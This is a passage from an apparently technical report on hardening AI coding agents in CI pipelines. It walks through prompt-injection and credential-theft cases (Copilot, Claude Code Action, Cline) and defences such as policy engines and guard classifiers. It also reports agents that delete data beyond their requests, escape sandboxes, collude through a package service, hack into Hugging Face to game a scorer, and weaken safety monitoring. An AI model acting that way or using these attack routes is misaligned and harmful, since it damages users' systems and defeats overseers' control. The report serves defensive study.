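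Copilot's agent had the most protection, but all three layers failed. GitHub removed credentials from the environment of the agent's shell, but other programs on the same machine still held them. The scanner that checked commits for secrets didn't recognise the credentials in the agent's commit. The firewall restricted network access to approved destinations, but it had to allow GitHub, and the commit left that way. Anthropic has described a similar leak from its Claude Cowork product through an approved domain. The Copilot attack needed a person to assign the issue to the agent, but that person would have seen only a harmless request. GitHub called the exposure a known architectural limitation and said it was exploring further restrictions.

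These were also demonstrations, and Guan doesn't report that anyone used the attacks to steal from a real project. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from jobs triggered by outsiders' pull requests. This should protect many users of Claude Code Security Review, but some projects have lifted the restriction. It also doesn't protect jobs triggered by issues, such as Google's.

None of the three vendors issued a CVE or a public advisory, according to *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026). Guan told Lyons that some users had pinned their setups to a vulnerable version. A security team that tracks flaws by CVE would have had no entry to alert it.

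### Deciding who may start the agent

Many teams try to prevent hijacking by letting only trusted people start the agent. Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs Claude Code in a pipeline, accepts only users with write access to the repository by default. RyotaK (2026), in *Poisoning Claude Code*, found that the check also accepted any GitHub App, an account that belongs to software. Anyone can create an app and use it to open issues on a public repository, even if the project's administrators never approved or installed it.

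By default, the action could write to code, issues, pull requests and the files that define the pipeline. An attacker who got past the check and hijacked the agent could obtain a token with those rights. Anthropic also ran the action on the repository that holds its source code, so an attacker could have changed that code and reached every project that used the action. RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, made a test commit to demonstrate the flaw and reported it on 12 January 2026. Anthropic fixed it four days later by making the action refuse apps by default.

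RyotaK also found that Anthropic's example configuration for sorting issues, which many projects had copied, let anyone start the agent. Anthropic's documentation had warned that letting anyone start the agent was risky and suited only jobs with very limited permissions, such as permission to label issues. RyotaK showed that even this permission was too broad, because it also allows editing issues. An attacker could alter a trusted user's issue before a more powerful agent read it, and that agent would treat the text as coming from the trusted user. The sorting job also held an Anthropic API key, which is itself worth stealing.

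These configuration problems took longer to fix, with several rounds of repairs and new bypasses between February and April. Anthropic now ignores issues and comments edited after the job starts, has turned off a public job summary that could leak secrets, and removes credentials from the environment of programs the agent starts. It rated the vulnerabilities 7.8 and paid RyotaK $4,800 in total.

RyotaK, who has reported about 50 ways around Claude Code's permission system, still advises against opening the action to everyone. Microsoft (2026) reported in June that the action could expose pipeline secrets when it processed untrusted GitHub content. RyotaK's attacks were demonstrations, but attackers had already exploited variants of the configuration problem, including one at Cline.

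### The Cline theft

Cline makes an open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an AI agent to their pipeline to sort incoming issues. The agent ran through Anthropic's GitHub action and had shell access, and any GitHub user could trigger it. Its GitHub permissions let it read the repository and edit issues but not push code.

However, the job shared a cache of reusable files with the nightly release job, which trusted those files and held the credentials for publishing Cline's software. Someone who hijacked the sorting agent could therefore leave altered files in the cache and gain control of the release job when it next ran. A review of the agent's own permissions would have missed this, because the most valuable credentials belonged to another job.

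The nightly credentials could also publish ordinary releases (Khan, 2026, *Clinejection*). Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, reported it on 1 January and followed up three times without a response from Cline. Cline removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes of Khan's public post on 9 February, but someone may already have exploited the flaw. GitHub archives cited in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* show an issue with a prompt injection on 28 January, and Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly release job from 31 January to 3 February.

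According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), staff then deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages, while replacing the company's credentials, and left the exposed one active. The registry's management page showed no active tokens, so the job appeared complete. On 10 February Khan passed on an anonymous claim that the credentials still worked. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked them all.

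On 17 February somebody used the surviving token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. That version stayed available for about eight hours and installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source project, on users' machines. Cline compared the release with the previous one and found the main program unchanged. With the same token, the intruder could have published malware.

This is the only case of the four where someone is known to have used a stolen credential. The agent's role in the theft is likely but not proven. Khan calls the sorting job the most obvious route, and Cline describes that route but doesn't show that the thief took it.

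Cline removed its AI sorting jobs and stopped using caches in any job that handles publishing credentials. It also replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a particular pipeline run, and it now tests that revoked credentials no longer work. Cline concluded that giving an agent a shell in a job that reads untrusted text amounts to giving every GitHub user a shell.

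### Instruction files and early settings

An instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, is more dangerous than an ordinary issue or code comment because the harness presents it to the model as the project's own guidance. An attacker who changes this file doesn't have to get the model to mistake content for an instruction, as an attacker who writes in an issue does. For example, a line telling agents to skip a certain folder during security reviews could look like normal housekeeping.

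The harness also reloads the file whenever the agent starts, so one malicious change can affect every later session. Anthropic warns of the same problem with product memory and the saved state of long-running agents. In a pipeline, a pull request can change the instruction file. If the job loads the version from the pull request, the agent will review an outsider's code using instructions the outsider wrote.

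Settings files can be even worse, because the harness may act on them without involving the model. Claude Code's project settings can define hooks, commands that the harness runs automatically at certain points. Claude Code shows a trust prompt when a developer opens an unfamiliar folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run before the developer had answered the prompt.

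In the most direct case, Claude Code read the project's settings during startup and ran a hook from them. A developer who had only downloaded a repository to review a pull request could therefore run an attacker's code by opening the folder. In the other two cases, Claude Code also processed input from a folder that the user hadn't yet agreed to trust. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before reading or running a project's configuration. No prompt injection was involved, so a model that resisted it perfectly would not have prevented any of the three.

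The fix relies on developers thinking about the question. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and paid less attention as the prompts piled up. That figure covers requests for individual actions, so people may take more care when deciding whether to trust a folder. On a runner, usually nobody is available to answer, so the team has to decide in advance whose settings and instruction files the agent will load. Loading them only from the main branch, where someone has reviewed them, would keep out changes from an unmerged pull request.

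Agents can also pass malicious instructions to each other. Anthropic warns that a main agent may trust a sub-agent's output more than the original text because the output seems to come from within its own system. In a scanning harness, a search agent could follow an instruction hidden in the code and then write a misleading finding for the verifier. Withholding the search agent's reasoning from the verifier reduces this risk, but the written finding can still carry the instruction.

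### Overstepping without an attacker

Agents can cause trouble even when nobody tries to hijack them. One team told Anthropic that its agent had answered a GitHub issue during a scan. The reply wasn't malicious, but an agent that has just found an unpatched flaw could disclose it in a public comment. Similarly, the agent described earlier discovered that it had network access after its team had told it that it had none.

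Anthropic has seen its own models escape a sandbox to complete a task and search a repository's history for the answers to a coding test. It argues that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding workarounds that nobody thought to forbid. So overstepping may not disappear as models improve.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents overstep on harmless requests. It counts an action as overeager if the request doesn't authorise it, even implicitly, and it either changes something or reads sensitive data. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and a backup with the only copy of some production credentials. A cautious agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Three of the four agent products deleted the credentials.

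The main benchmark has 500 scenarios. Qu and colleagues made about 7,500 runs in total, across 15 pairings of agent product and model, with the products' permission checks turned off. Ordinary code judged whether each run had crossed a boundary. For the three models that they tested in all four products, the share of runs with an overeager action was:

| Agent product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
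|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

How often an agent overstepped depended more on the harness than on the model. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing. Asking didn't seem to keep OpenHands from finishing its work, since it had the highest completion rate of the four harnesses, at 74.8%. The comparison may favor OpenHands, because Qu and colleagues left out its runs that timed out. It is also unclear how well the result applies to pipelines, where an agent that asks a question may get no answer.

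Stating the limits in the prompt seems to help, though it's hard to say how much. In a smaller test of 76 scenarios with Claude Code, Qu and colleagues removed a passage stating what the agent was allowed to do. The overeager rate rose from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6 and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6. But in the main benchmark, where other details of the scenarios also varied, the effect with GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points. A clear statement of scope is easy to write, but these results don't justify relying on it as a barrier.

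The rates in the table are probably somewhat too high. When a person rechecked 50 runs, the automatic judge had missed no overeager actions, but about a quarter of the runs it had flagged were acceptable. All of those errors came from one type of scenario, which was also among the most frequently flagged in most of the tests.

*SNARE* (2026), a related benchmark, found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of 10,000 runs with four agents and five models. It adapts its scenarios to provoke this behaviour, so the figure is not an estimate of the rate in everyday work. Qu and colleagues cite serious accidents outside benchmarks, including a Replit agent that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025 and a Cursor agent that erased the production database and backup of a company called PocketOS in 2026.

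### Agents with an impossible task

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their ability to write exploits on a benchmark called ExploitGym. For the test, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse offensive security work. It had given the agents no direct internet access, only an internal service for installing software packages. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service, reached the internet and took test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. They also got into four accounts on other services with credentials they found exposed online. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company revoked the affected credentials and notified law enforcement.

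The evaluation group METR investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had communicated through the package service, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI describes the attack as a search for solutions, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the automatic scorer worked. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the very long transcripts and warns that these agents were often unreliable.

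According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had already used the package service to communicate in May and had caused an outage by compromising it in early July. OpenAI also reported in October 2026 that agents carrying out routine instructions had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat in July had impossible tasks, because the benchmark's developers had unintentionally assigned them flaws that couldn't be exploited. A vulnerability harness routinely creates the same situation, since many suspected flaws aren't real and no honest attempt will produce a working exploit for those. Cloudflare's agents, which edited source code until their exploits worked, may have been responding to similar pressure on a much smaller scale. A harness can ease that pressure by accepting "not exploitable" as a successful result.

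## Deterministic policy checks outside the model

An agent told never to publish a package will usually comply, but it may misread the instruction, lose track of it in a long session or obey an attacker's text instead. Withholding the credential it needs to publish is more reliable, because nothing the model reads can change what it has access to. Teams can set similar limits with deterministic policy checks. These are rules that ordinary code enforces outside the model, and they give the same verdict on the same input. A check that every action must pass through is called a policy chokepoint.

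### Written rules and enforced rules

Developers using Claude Code can write "do not run this command" in the instruction file CLAUDE.md, where the model reads it, or they can configure a deny rule, which blocks the command before it runs. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Ting Yan (2026) examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files to find out how many of their security rules had a matching built-in control.

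The study extracted 4,661 lines and sentences containing words such as "must" and "never". A language model classified 870 of them as security rules and compared each with Claude Code's documented controls. Two security practitioners independently labelled a sample of 180 without seeing the model's answers. The result depended mainly on how closely a control had to match the rule:

| Who judged | Standard | Rules with a matching control |
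|---|---|---|
| Language model | Loose | 16.6% |
| One practitioner | Loose | 14.3% |
| Both practitioners, after settling their disagreements | Strict | 4.4% |

Under the strict standard, the control had to cover the whole rule, including any conditions. A ban on one named command met this standard. A rule to publish a package only when making a release did not, because a deny rule would block publication every time. A ban on committing passwords also fell short, because Claude Code's permission rules can match commands and file paths but not the contents of a commit. A rule's wording didn't reliably show whether a control matched it, and Claude Code doesn't show developers this either.

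A rule without a matching control may still be enforced. Yan didn't count hooks or other tools that require extra code, and a secret scanner could enforce the ban on committing passwords. Small projects also dominated the sample, and 58% of the repositories had no stars on GitHub. But the system described in *ActPlane* (2026), which enforces rules through the operating system, also had limited reach. It could apply to only 21 of the 217 tasks in a coding benchmark, because the others had no rules that an operating system can enforce. Most rules that developers write therefore seem to need either custom code or a model's judgement.

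### What instructions can achieve

Instructions in the prompt are still useful, especially for rules that are hard to express in code. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLSHIELD*, argue that such instructions suit teams that use a model through a provider's interface and can't retrain it. Their method turns known attacks into a security document of up to 10,000 characters, which contains warning signs and instructions to refuse harmful requests. The harness adds the document to the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, before the session starts. This requires no second model and adds about 2,400 tokens to the prompt.

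Wu and colleagues tested six models on RedCode, a benchmark of harmful requests to coding agents:

| Defence | Harmful actions that succeeded | Severity of malware written (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 3.37 |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model | 42.7% | 1.40 |
| One document for all types of attack | 43.6% | 0.58 |
| One document for each group of related attacks | 36.2% | Not tested |
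| One document for each type of attack | 14.5% | 0.42 |

The narrowest documents worked best, but a team has to know in advance which type of attack to expect. With the general document, more than two in five harmful actions still succeeded. Protection against harmful actions also weakened when the researchers reworded the requests, for instance by giving the model a persona to play. Under that attack, 47.8% of harmful actions succeeded with a general document built from agents' past failures, compared with 43.2% with Llama Guard 3. The researchers didn't tailor the rewording to the documents, so a determined attacker might do better.

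The documents rarely made models refuse legitimate work. On 731 ordinary programming tasks, the general document built from known attacks caused refusals about 0.14% of the time, but one document built from past failures made one model refuse 16.3% of the tasks. Wu and colleagues measured only refusals, so we don't know whether the agents could still complete their work. They also didn't separate out instructions hidden in files or issues, which are the main threat to a pipeline agent.

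These results fit with Qu and colleagues' finding that stating the scope in the prompt reduces overstepping. A clear instruction can make harmful attempts less frequent, and Wu and colleagues recommend theirs as an inexpensive first layer of defence. But a 14.5% failure rate would be far too high if the instruction were the only protection on a publishing token.

### Policy engines first, guard models second

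Czarniak recommends two layers of defence for agents in production. The first is deterministic policy engines that act as chokepoints. The second is defences that rely on a model's reasoning, such as guard models, which screen an agent's inputs, actions or outputs.

The layers suit different decisions. Ordinary code can determine whether a request would write to the main branch, and gives the same answer every time. It can't tell whether a comment in the source code is innocent or an attempt to mislead the agent, so a model has to estimate that. Czarniak divides incident response similarly: AI may recommend an action, but only pre-tested, hardcoded procedures should carry it out. Mandiant's guide doesn't explain how to build the policy engine, but GitHub has published a detailed design for one.

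### One run of GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents inside GitHub Actions, where a hijacked agent could normally read the job's credentials and contact any website. GitHub's *Under the hood* assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, and explains how the company splits the work into stages with different permissions.

Suppose a maintainer wants an agent to investigate each new bug report and propose a fix. The maintainer describes the job in plain language in a Markdown file. Settings at the top of the file list the tools and websites the agent may use and the changes it may propose.

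A compiler then turns the file into a GitHub Actions workflow. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the compiler rejects invalid settings and pins outside components to exact versions. In strict mode, it also refuses to compile a workflow that gives the agent write permissions or uses wildcards in the list of websites. The model interprets the plain-language description, while ordinary code enforces the settings.

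When someone opens an issue, the workflow checks whether that person's role allows them to start it. It then disables mentions of other users in the issue's text, converts HTML tags, removes links to unapproved sites and cuts off very long text. These changes block some tricks, but an instruction in plain English passes through unchanged.

The agent can read the repository but can't write to it. To propose a pull request, it calls an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. The server checks the request's format and saves it to a file, so nothing changes on GitHub yet. After the agent finishes, a guard model inspects the proposed changes. A separate job, which has write permission but doesn't run the agent, then gets the file from GitHub's artifact storage.

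The job with write permission then filters the requests by type, number and content. GitHub gives the example of a limit of three pull requests per run. If the maintainer in this example chose the same limit, the filters would affect a hijacked agent as follows:

| Filter | Maintainer's setting | Effect on a hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Pull requests only | It can't post comments or create issues |
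| Number | At most three per run | If it requests 50 pull requests, no more than three go through |
| Content | No credentials or unapproved links | The job removes those it recognises from the text |

The cap of three pull requests per run keeps a single hijacked run from flooding the maintainers, but any of the three could contain a hidden vulnerability. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) notes that an agent may still produce plausible but inappropriate content within its limits. A person therefore still has to review the pull requests before merging them. The check on who may start the workflow matters too, because an attacker who could start 20 runs could cause 60 pull requests.

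The specification also requires that the agent be able to report that no action is needed, that a tool or some data is missing, or that the task is incomplete. An agent with an impossible task therefore has a legitimate way to stop without proposing a change.

### Three layers and the current specification

GitHub divides these protections into three layers:

| Layer | Main parts | What it controls | What can defeat it |
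|---|---|---|---|
| Substrate | The runner's virtual machine, containers, a firewall and proxies | Which memory, files and network destinations each component can reach | A flaw in the operating system, the container software or the firewall |
| Configuration | The compiled workflow, the website list and the tokens | Which components exist, how they connect and which credentials each one holds | Settings that are too permissive |
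| Planning | The stages of the run and the filters on proposed changes | When each component is active and what it can pass to the next stage | Badly designed stages, or filters that are too loose |

The planning layer depends on the other two. If a maintainer mistakenly gave the agent a token with write access, the agent could bypass the filters and change the repository directly. Correct settings are also of little use if the agent can break out of its container and take another component's credentials.

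GitHub keeps the API key for the model provider out of the agent's container. A separate proxy holds the key and forwards the agent's requests to the model, so a hijacked agent can't simply copy the key. But GitHub warns that the proxy doesn't authenticate separate callers inside the container, so malicious code running there could presumably still use the model at the team's expense.

The current specification, dated 1 October 2026, is still a working draft. It keeps the basic design and adds restrictions that *Under the hood* doesn't mention. Two of them address weaknesses like those exploited in the attacks described earlier.

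By default, the job with write permission can change only the issue or pull request that triggered the run. The agent can choose a different one only if the workflow's author explicitly allows it. This would make it much harder to alter a trusted user's issue, as RyotaK's attack did.

The specification also separates saved data by how much GitHub trusts the run that produced it. Each of the four trust levels (merged, approved, unapproved and none) has its own branch of the cache. This is meant to prevent a more trusted run from using data saved by a less trusted one without checking where it came from, which was possible with Cline's shared cache.

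### Policy engines for tool calls

GitHub's filters cover a fixed list of changes to a repository. Researchers have also built policy engines that check every tool call an agent makes.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call against rules about the tool's name and the values passed to it. A rule might allow an agent to send a Slack message, but only to one person. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

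Because an attacker's text could influence those proposals, Progent checks them with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. Progent automatically replaces P with a new policy P′ only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't. Any other change requires approval.

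In one example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the agent is only allowed to search for that email. The email contains instructions to summarise the user's recent messages and post the summary to Slack, so the policy model proposes access to the tools needed, which requires approval. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, Progent automatically limits its messages to that name. The agent then reads a malicious email with instructions to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if the policy model responds by proposing permission to send email, this would expand the agent's access and so require approval.

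Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted instructions, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, another agent security benchmark. In these tests the system approved every policy expansion automatically, to represent a careless user, so the results show that the model wrote fairly good policies but don't test the approval step. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so reviewers may pay more attention to them than Claude Code users do to its frequent permission prompts.

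Progent checks one call at a time, but an attack can also depend on where information came from. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with mandatory access control, in which a central policy sets rules that individual agents can't waive. The paper's system, SEAgent, labels each agent, tool and database and tracks the information that flows between them. A rule could, for example, stop information in a stranger's issue from reaching a tool that publishes software.

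SEAgent stopped every attack in its benchmark tests, including some in which one agent misled a more privileged one. It completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. However, Ji and colleagues assume that the tools are trustworthy and that agents exceed their privileges only when outside text prompts them to. The overeager agents in the previous section don't fit the second assumption.

Other checks happen before an agent starts work. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) describes a system that rejects altered agent definitions, refuses to give agents tools above their permission level, and blocks commands associated with known attacks on software suppliers. It also allows only three automatic repair attempts before a person must step in. The system caught all 45 violations that Madatha planted: 10 altered files, 15 agents with excessive permissions,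 and 20 forbidden commands or file paths. Madatha stresses that this confirms only that each check works as designed and gives no evidence of how well the system would work in real use.

Madatha also surveyed 10,008 public repositories and found 6,145 configuration files for AI agents. Fewer than 1% of those files declared what the agent was allowed to do, compared with 33% of GitHub Actions workflow files. The figure for agent files is uncertain because the survey's software had trouble recognising permissions in them. Even declared limits may have no effect, since several coding tools do little to enforce them.

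### The difficulty of writing the policy

A policy engine's effectiveness depends on its policy. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why a good policy is harder to write for an agent than for ordinary software. A phone app usually does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. An agent receives a new task in ordinary language each time, which makes the permissions it needs harder to predict.

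In one example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. A suitable policy would let the agent open that issue and write in the comment box, but do nothing else. The user then asks for a summary of the issue, so the policy has to change. Erasing the agent's context and starting again would be secure, but the agent would lose useful information. Keeping the context means writing the new policy while that context may contain an attacker's text.

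In *Sapien*, an approach from Google (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a new policy for each task, seeing only the user's request and the tools' documentation. Text that the agent finds later normally can't influence the policy, but the policy can still use facts that the agent discovers. For example, if a user asks the agent to refund someone who sent money last week, the agent must first look up the transactions. It may then send money only to a sender and in an amount listed there.

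Some requests tell the agent to follow instructions it hasn't read yet, such as those in a to-do list. Sapien leaves a gap in the policy for these requests and fills it once the agent has fetched the instructions. This is less secure because an attacker may have written some of them.

Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker already had full control of the agent, then checked whether the policy would allow the attack. They compared Sapien with a simple list of allowed tools for each task:

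| Test | Attacks | Blocked by tool list | Blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 per model | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, one model | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Part of Toolathlon, four models | 40 per model | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

Toolathlon is a closer match for a pipeline agent because its tasks are longer and its attacks misuse tools that the agent needs for its work. In the full test, a third of these attacks still got past Sapien's policies. Sapien's figures aren't comparable with Progent's, because Progent's tests also gave the model a chance to resist the attack.

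The protection had little effect on how many tasks the agents completed. On AgentDojo, they finished one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than unrestricted agents. Tasks took longer, mostly because of the time needed to write the policy. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 seconds without any policy.

Of the Toolathlon attacks that Sapien didn't block, 84% depended on the meaning of text. In one task, an agent had to compile feedback from job interviews, and the attacker wanted it to change a rejection into a strong recommendation to hire. The policy could require the agent to write to the right file, but a fixed rule couldn't check whether the summary was accurate. Policy checks on a security agent have the same weakness, because the agent may not make any forbidden tool calls when a hidden comment leads it to report that vulnerable code is safe.

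Code can easily check the recipient and amount when a tool sends money, but a tool that runs any program is much harder to check. Tiffany and colleagues disabled one such tool in their tests, but an agent that has to compile software and run PoCs needs one. Policy checks on tool calls can therefore limit what a security agent does to the repository, but the team also needs to isolate the programs the agent runs.

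The model may also write the wrong policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) objects that existing systems usually rely on one unchecked model call to translate a request into rules. Ideally, the rules would allow exactly the actions that the request does, but nobody can check this directly because ordinary language is ambiguous. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Progent, whose guarantees depend on correct and complete policies. It adds that malicious text in a tool's results might cause an update to loosen the rules. Progent's approval step is meant to catch such updates, but it fails if the user approves them.

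Several projects try to catch errors before deployment. In *ActGov* (2026), a model drafts policies from the tools' specifications, records of normal work and past attacks. The system deploys them only if a solver finds no way to violate a set of security requirements. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026), one model writes rules from company documents and another criticises them. On a medical benchmark, these rules covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded ones. *NOMOS* (2026) also turns written policies into rules. When it checks a tool call, it uses facts from the user and from real tool results and ignores the agent's claims, so an agent can't get permission by falsely stating that the user has agreed.

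These checks can show that a policy is consistent with certain requirements, but someone still has to choose the right requirements. *ToolGuardian* (2026) states this limitation and recommends testing policies much like software, including with scenarios written by people who didn't write the rules. Teams also need to find rules that are too strict. *Permission Denied* (2026) proposes adding limits on network access, files and privileges to an existing coding benchmark, then measuring how much those limits reduce an agent's success.

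The problem is smaller for a pipeline agent with a narrow job than for a general assistant. The maintainer in the GitHub example only has to decide that the agent may read one repository, contact a few websites and propose up to three pull requests, and doesn't have to predict every step of an investigation. These rules can stay the same for every bug report. They don't ensure that a fix is good, but a maintainer can write and check them without help from a model.

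### Approval before the agent runs

The simplest gate requires a maintainer's approval before an agent runs on an outsider's contribution. The check is deterministic because the job can't start until someone approves it. Claude Code Security Review isn't hardened against prompt injection, so Anthropic advises projects in the tool's repository to use it only on trusted pull requests and to require approval for all external contributors. A rule that covered only first-time contributors would let an attacker skip approval after getting a spelling correction accepted.

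Requiring a maintainer's approval prevents strangers from starting the agent at will, and it needs no policy language or second model. But the maintainer has to notice anything suspicious in the contribution, including hidden text like the kind used in the attack on Copilot's agent. The maintainer also has to approve the exact version the agent will read, since an attacker could otherwise change the contribution after approval.

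GitHub argues in its specification that manual approval creates bottlenecks and defeats the purpose of automation. This is a serious problem for busy projects, although a maintainer who plans to review the pull request anyway may lose little time by looking at it before the agent does. A project could let the agent run without approval when it has no access to secrets and can't write anything, and require approval for jobs with more access.

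A rule about pull requests doesn't cover every way to start an agent. The attacks on Gemini CLI's repository and Cline's issue-triage agent began with GitHub issues, so those projects would have needed a separate check on who could trigger the job. Approving a contribution also doesn't protect against malicious text already in the project's code or in an outside library that the job installs.

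## Guard models and runtime monitoring

A guard model might catch malicious text that an approval check misses, because it can assess what the text means. Isbarov and colleagues contrast defences inside the model's context with limits that the pipeline enforces, which are harder for injected text to bypass. Guard models fall between the two. They run outside the agent, so text that hijacks the agent doesn't automatically hijack the guard, but the guard still only estimates whether text is malicious.

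### Where a guard can sit

*OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, includes a typical action guard. The guard receives the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and the agent's proposed action. It labels the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. If the action is allowed, the harness carries it out. Otherwise, the harness returns the guard's explanation to the agent, which proposes something else.

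Guards in other positions receive different material, and some can only warn:

| Position | What the guard receives | What it returns | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before content reaches the agent | Prompts, source code and documents | Filtered content, or a block | Google's Model Armor |
| On tool results | Files, web pages and program output that the agent has fetched | A warning next to the suspicious content | Claude Code's injection probe |
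| Before an action runs | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Permission, or a block with a reason | Claude Code's auto mode classifier |
| Before output is published | The agent's proposed changes and its original prompt | Pass or fail | GitHub's threat detection job |

Czarniak cites Model Armor as a guard that filters out sensitive data and blocks prompt injections before they reach the agent. False alarms are a particular concern for vulnerability scanners because the source code they read may include test files that legitimately contain attack text. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) found that one injection detector wrongly flagged between 1.35% and 7.40% of harmless web pages, depending on which view of the page it received. At those rates, scanning 1,000 harmless source files would produce between 14 and 74 false alarms.

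If the guard blocked every file it flagged, the agent couldn't scan those files. Claude Code's probe instead adds a warning telling the agent to treat the content as suspect and return to the user's request. The agent can still read the file, but the protection depends on the agent heeding the warning.

In GitHub's Agentic Workflows, the guard checks the agent's proposed changes for leaked credentials, malicious code and actions outside the task. Unless the guard returns a pass, the workflow fails before anything changes on GitHub. The guard uses the same AI engine as the agent with a different prompt, so the two may share blind spots. For this reason, Cloudflare chose a different model to recheck its findings. Teams can also add conventional scanners for secrets and vulnerable code at this stage.

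A system with several agents also needs checks between them. When a main agent gives a sub-agent a task, the sub-agent's guard would treat the task as the user's request, even if the main agent had invented it. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the handover, while it can still compare the task with what the user wrote. It also reviews the sub-agent's actions before the results return, in case something the sub-agent read has hijacked it. If this second check finds a problem, it only adds a warning.

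### How auto mode decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves actions instead of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, most actions never reach the classifier. The harness lets the agent read and search files, and edit files inside the project folder, because developers can review those edits later. The classifier examines shell commands, web requests, external tools and changes outside the folder. Auto mode also suspends any broad permissions the user has granted, such as permission to run every shell command, because they would let the riskiest actions bypass the classifier.

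The classifier therefore doesn't check a security agent's patch as the agent writes it, so a later test or reviewer has to catch any bad fix inside the project folder.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes the tool results because hostile text usually enters through them. The classifier can often judge an action without the tool results. For example, an attempt to send credentials to an outside website is suspicious whether or not the agent was following instructions in a file.

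More than 20 default rules describe what to block, including destroying data, disabling logs, using credentials the agent happened to find, and pushing code directly to the main branch. The classifier also takes into account what the user authorised. For example, a request to clean up branches doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them. By default, the classifier trusts only the repository the agent is working in, but teams can add their own servers and storage.

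A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. Anthropic measured both:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data thefts missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

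The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through more of the dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user.

When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and instructs it to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and asks a person. On a pipeline runner, where nobody can answer, Claude Code ends the process instead, so teams that run security agents this way can expect some jobs to stop before they finish.

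Interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code now start in auto mode. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that a repository's settings can't switch auto mode on. This closes one way for a malicious project to loosen the agent's permissions.

### Tests of action guards

Anthropic says auto mode catches about 83% of overeager behaviours, a figure based on the 17% miss rate. The sample had only 52 actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample is small because each case required Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session. It also came from Anthropic's own staff, whose work may differ from other teams' work.

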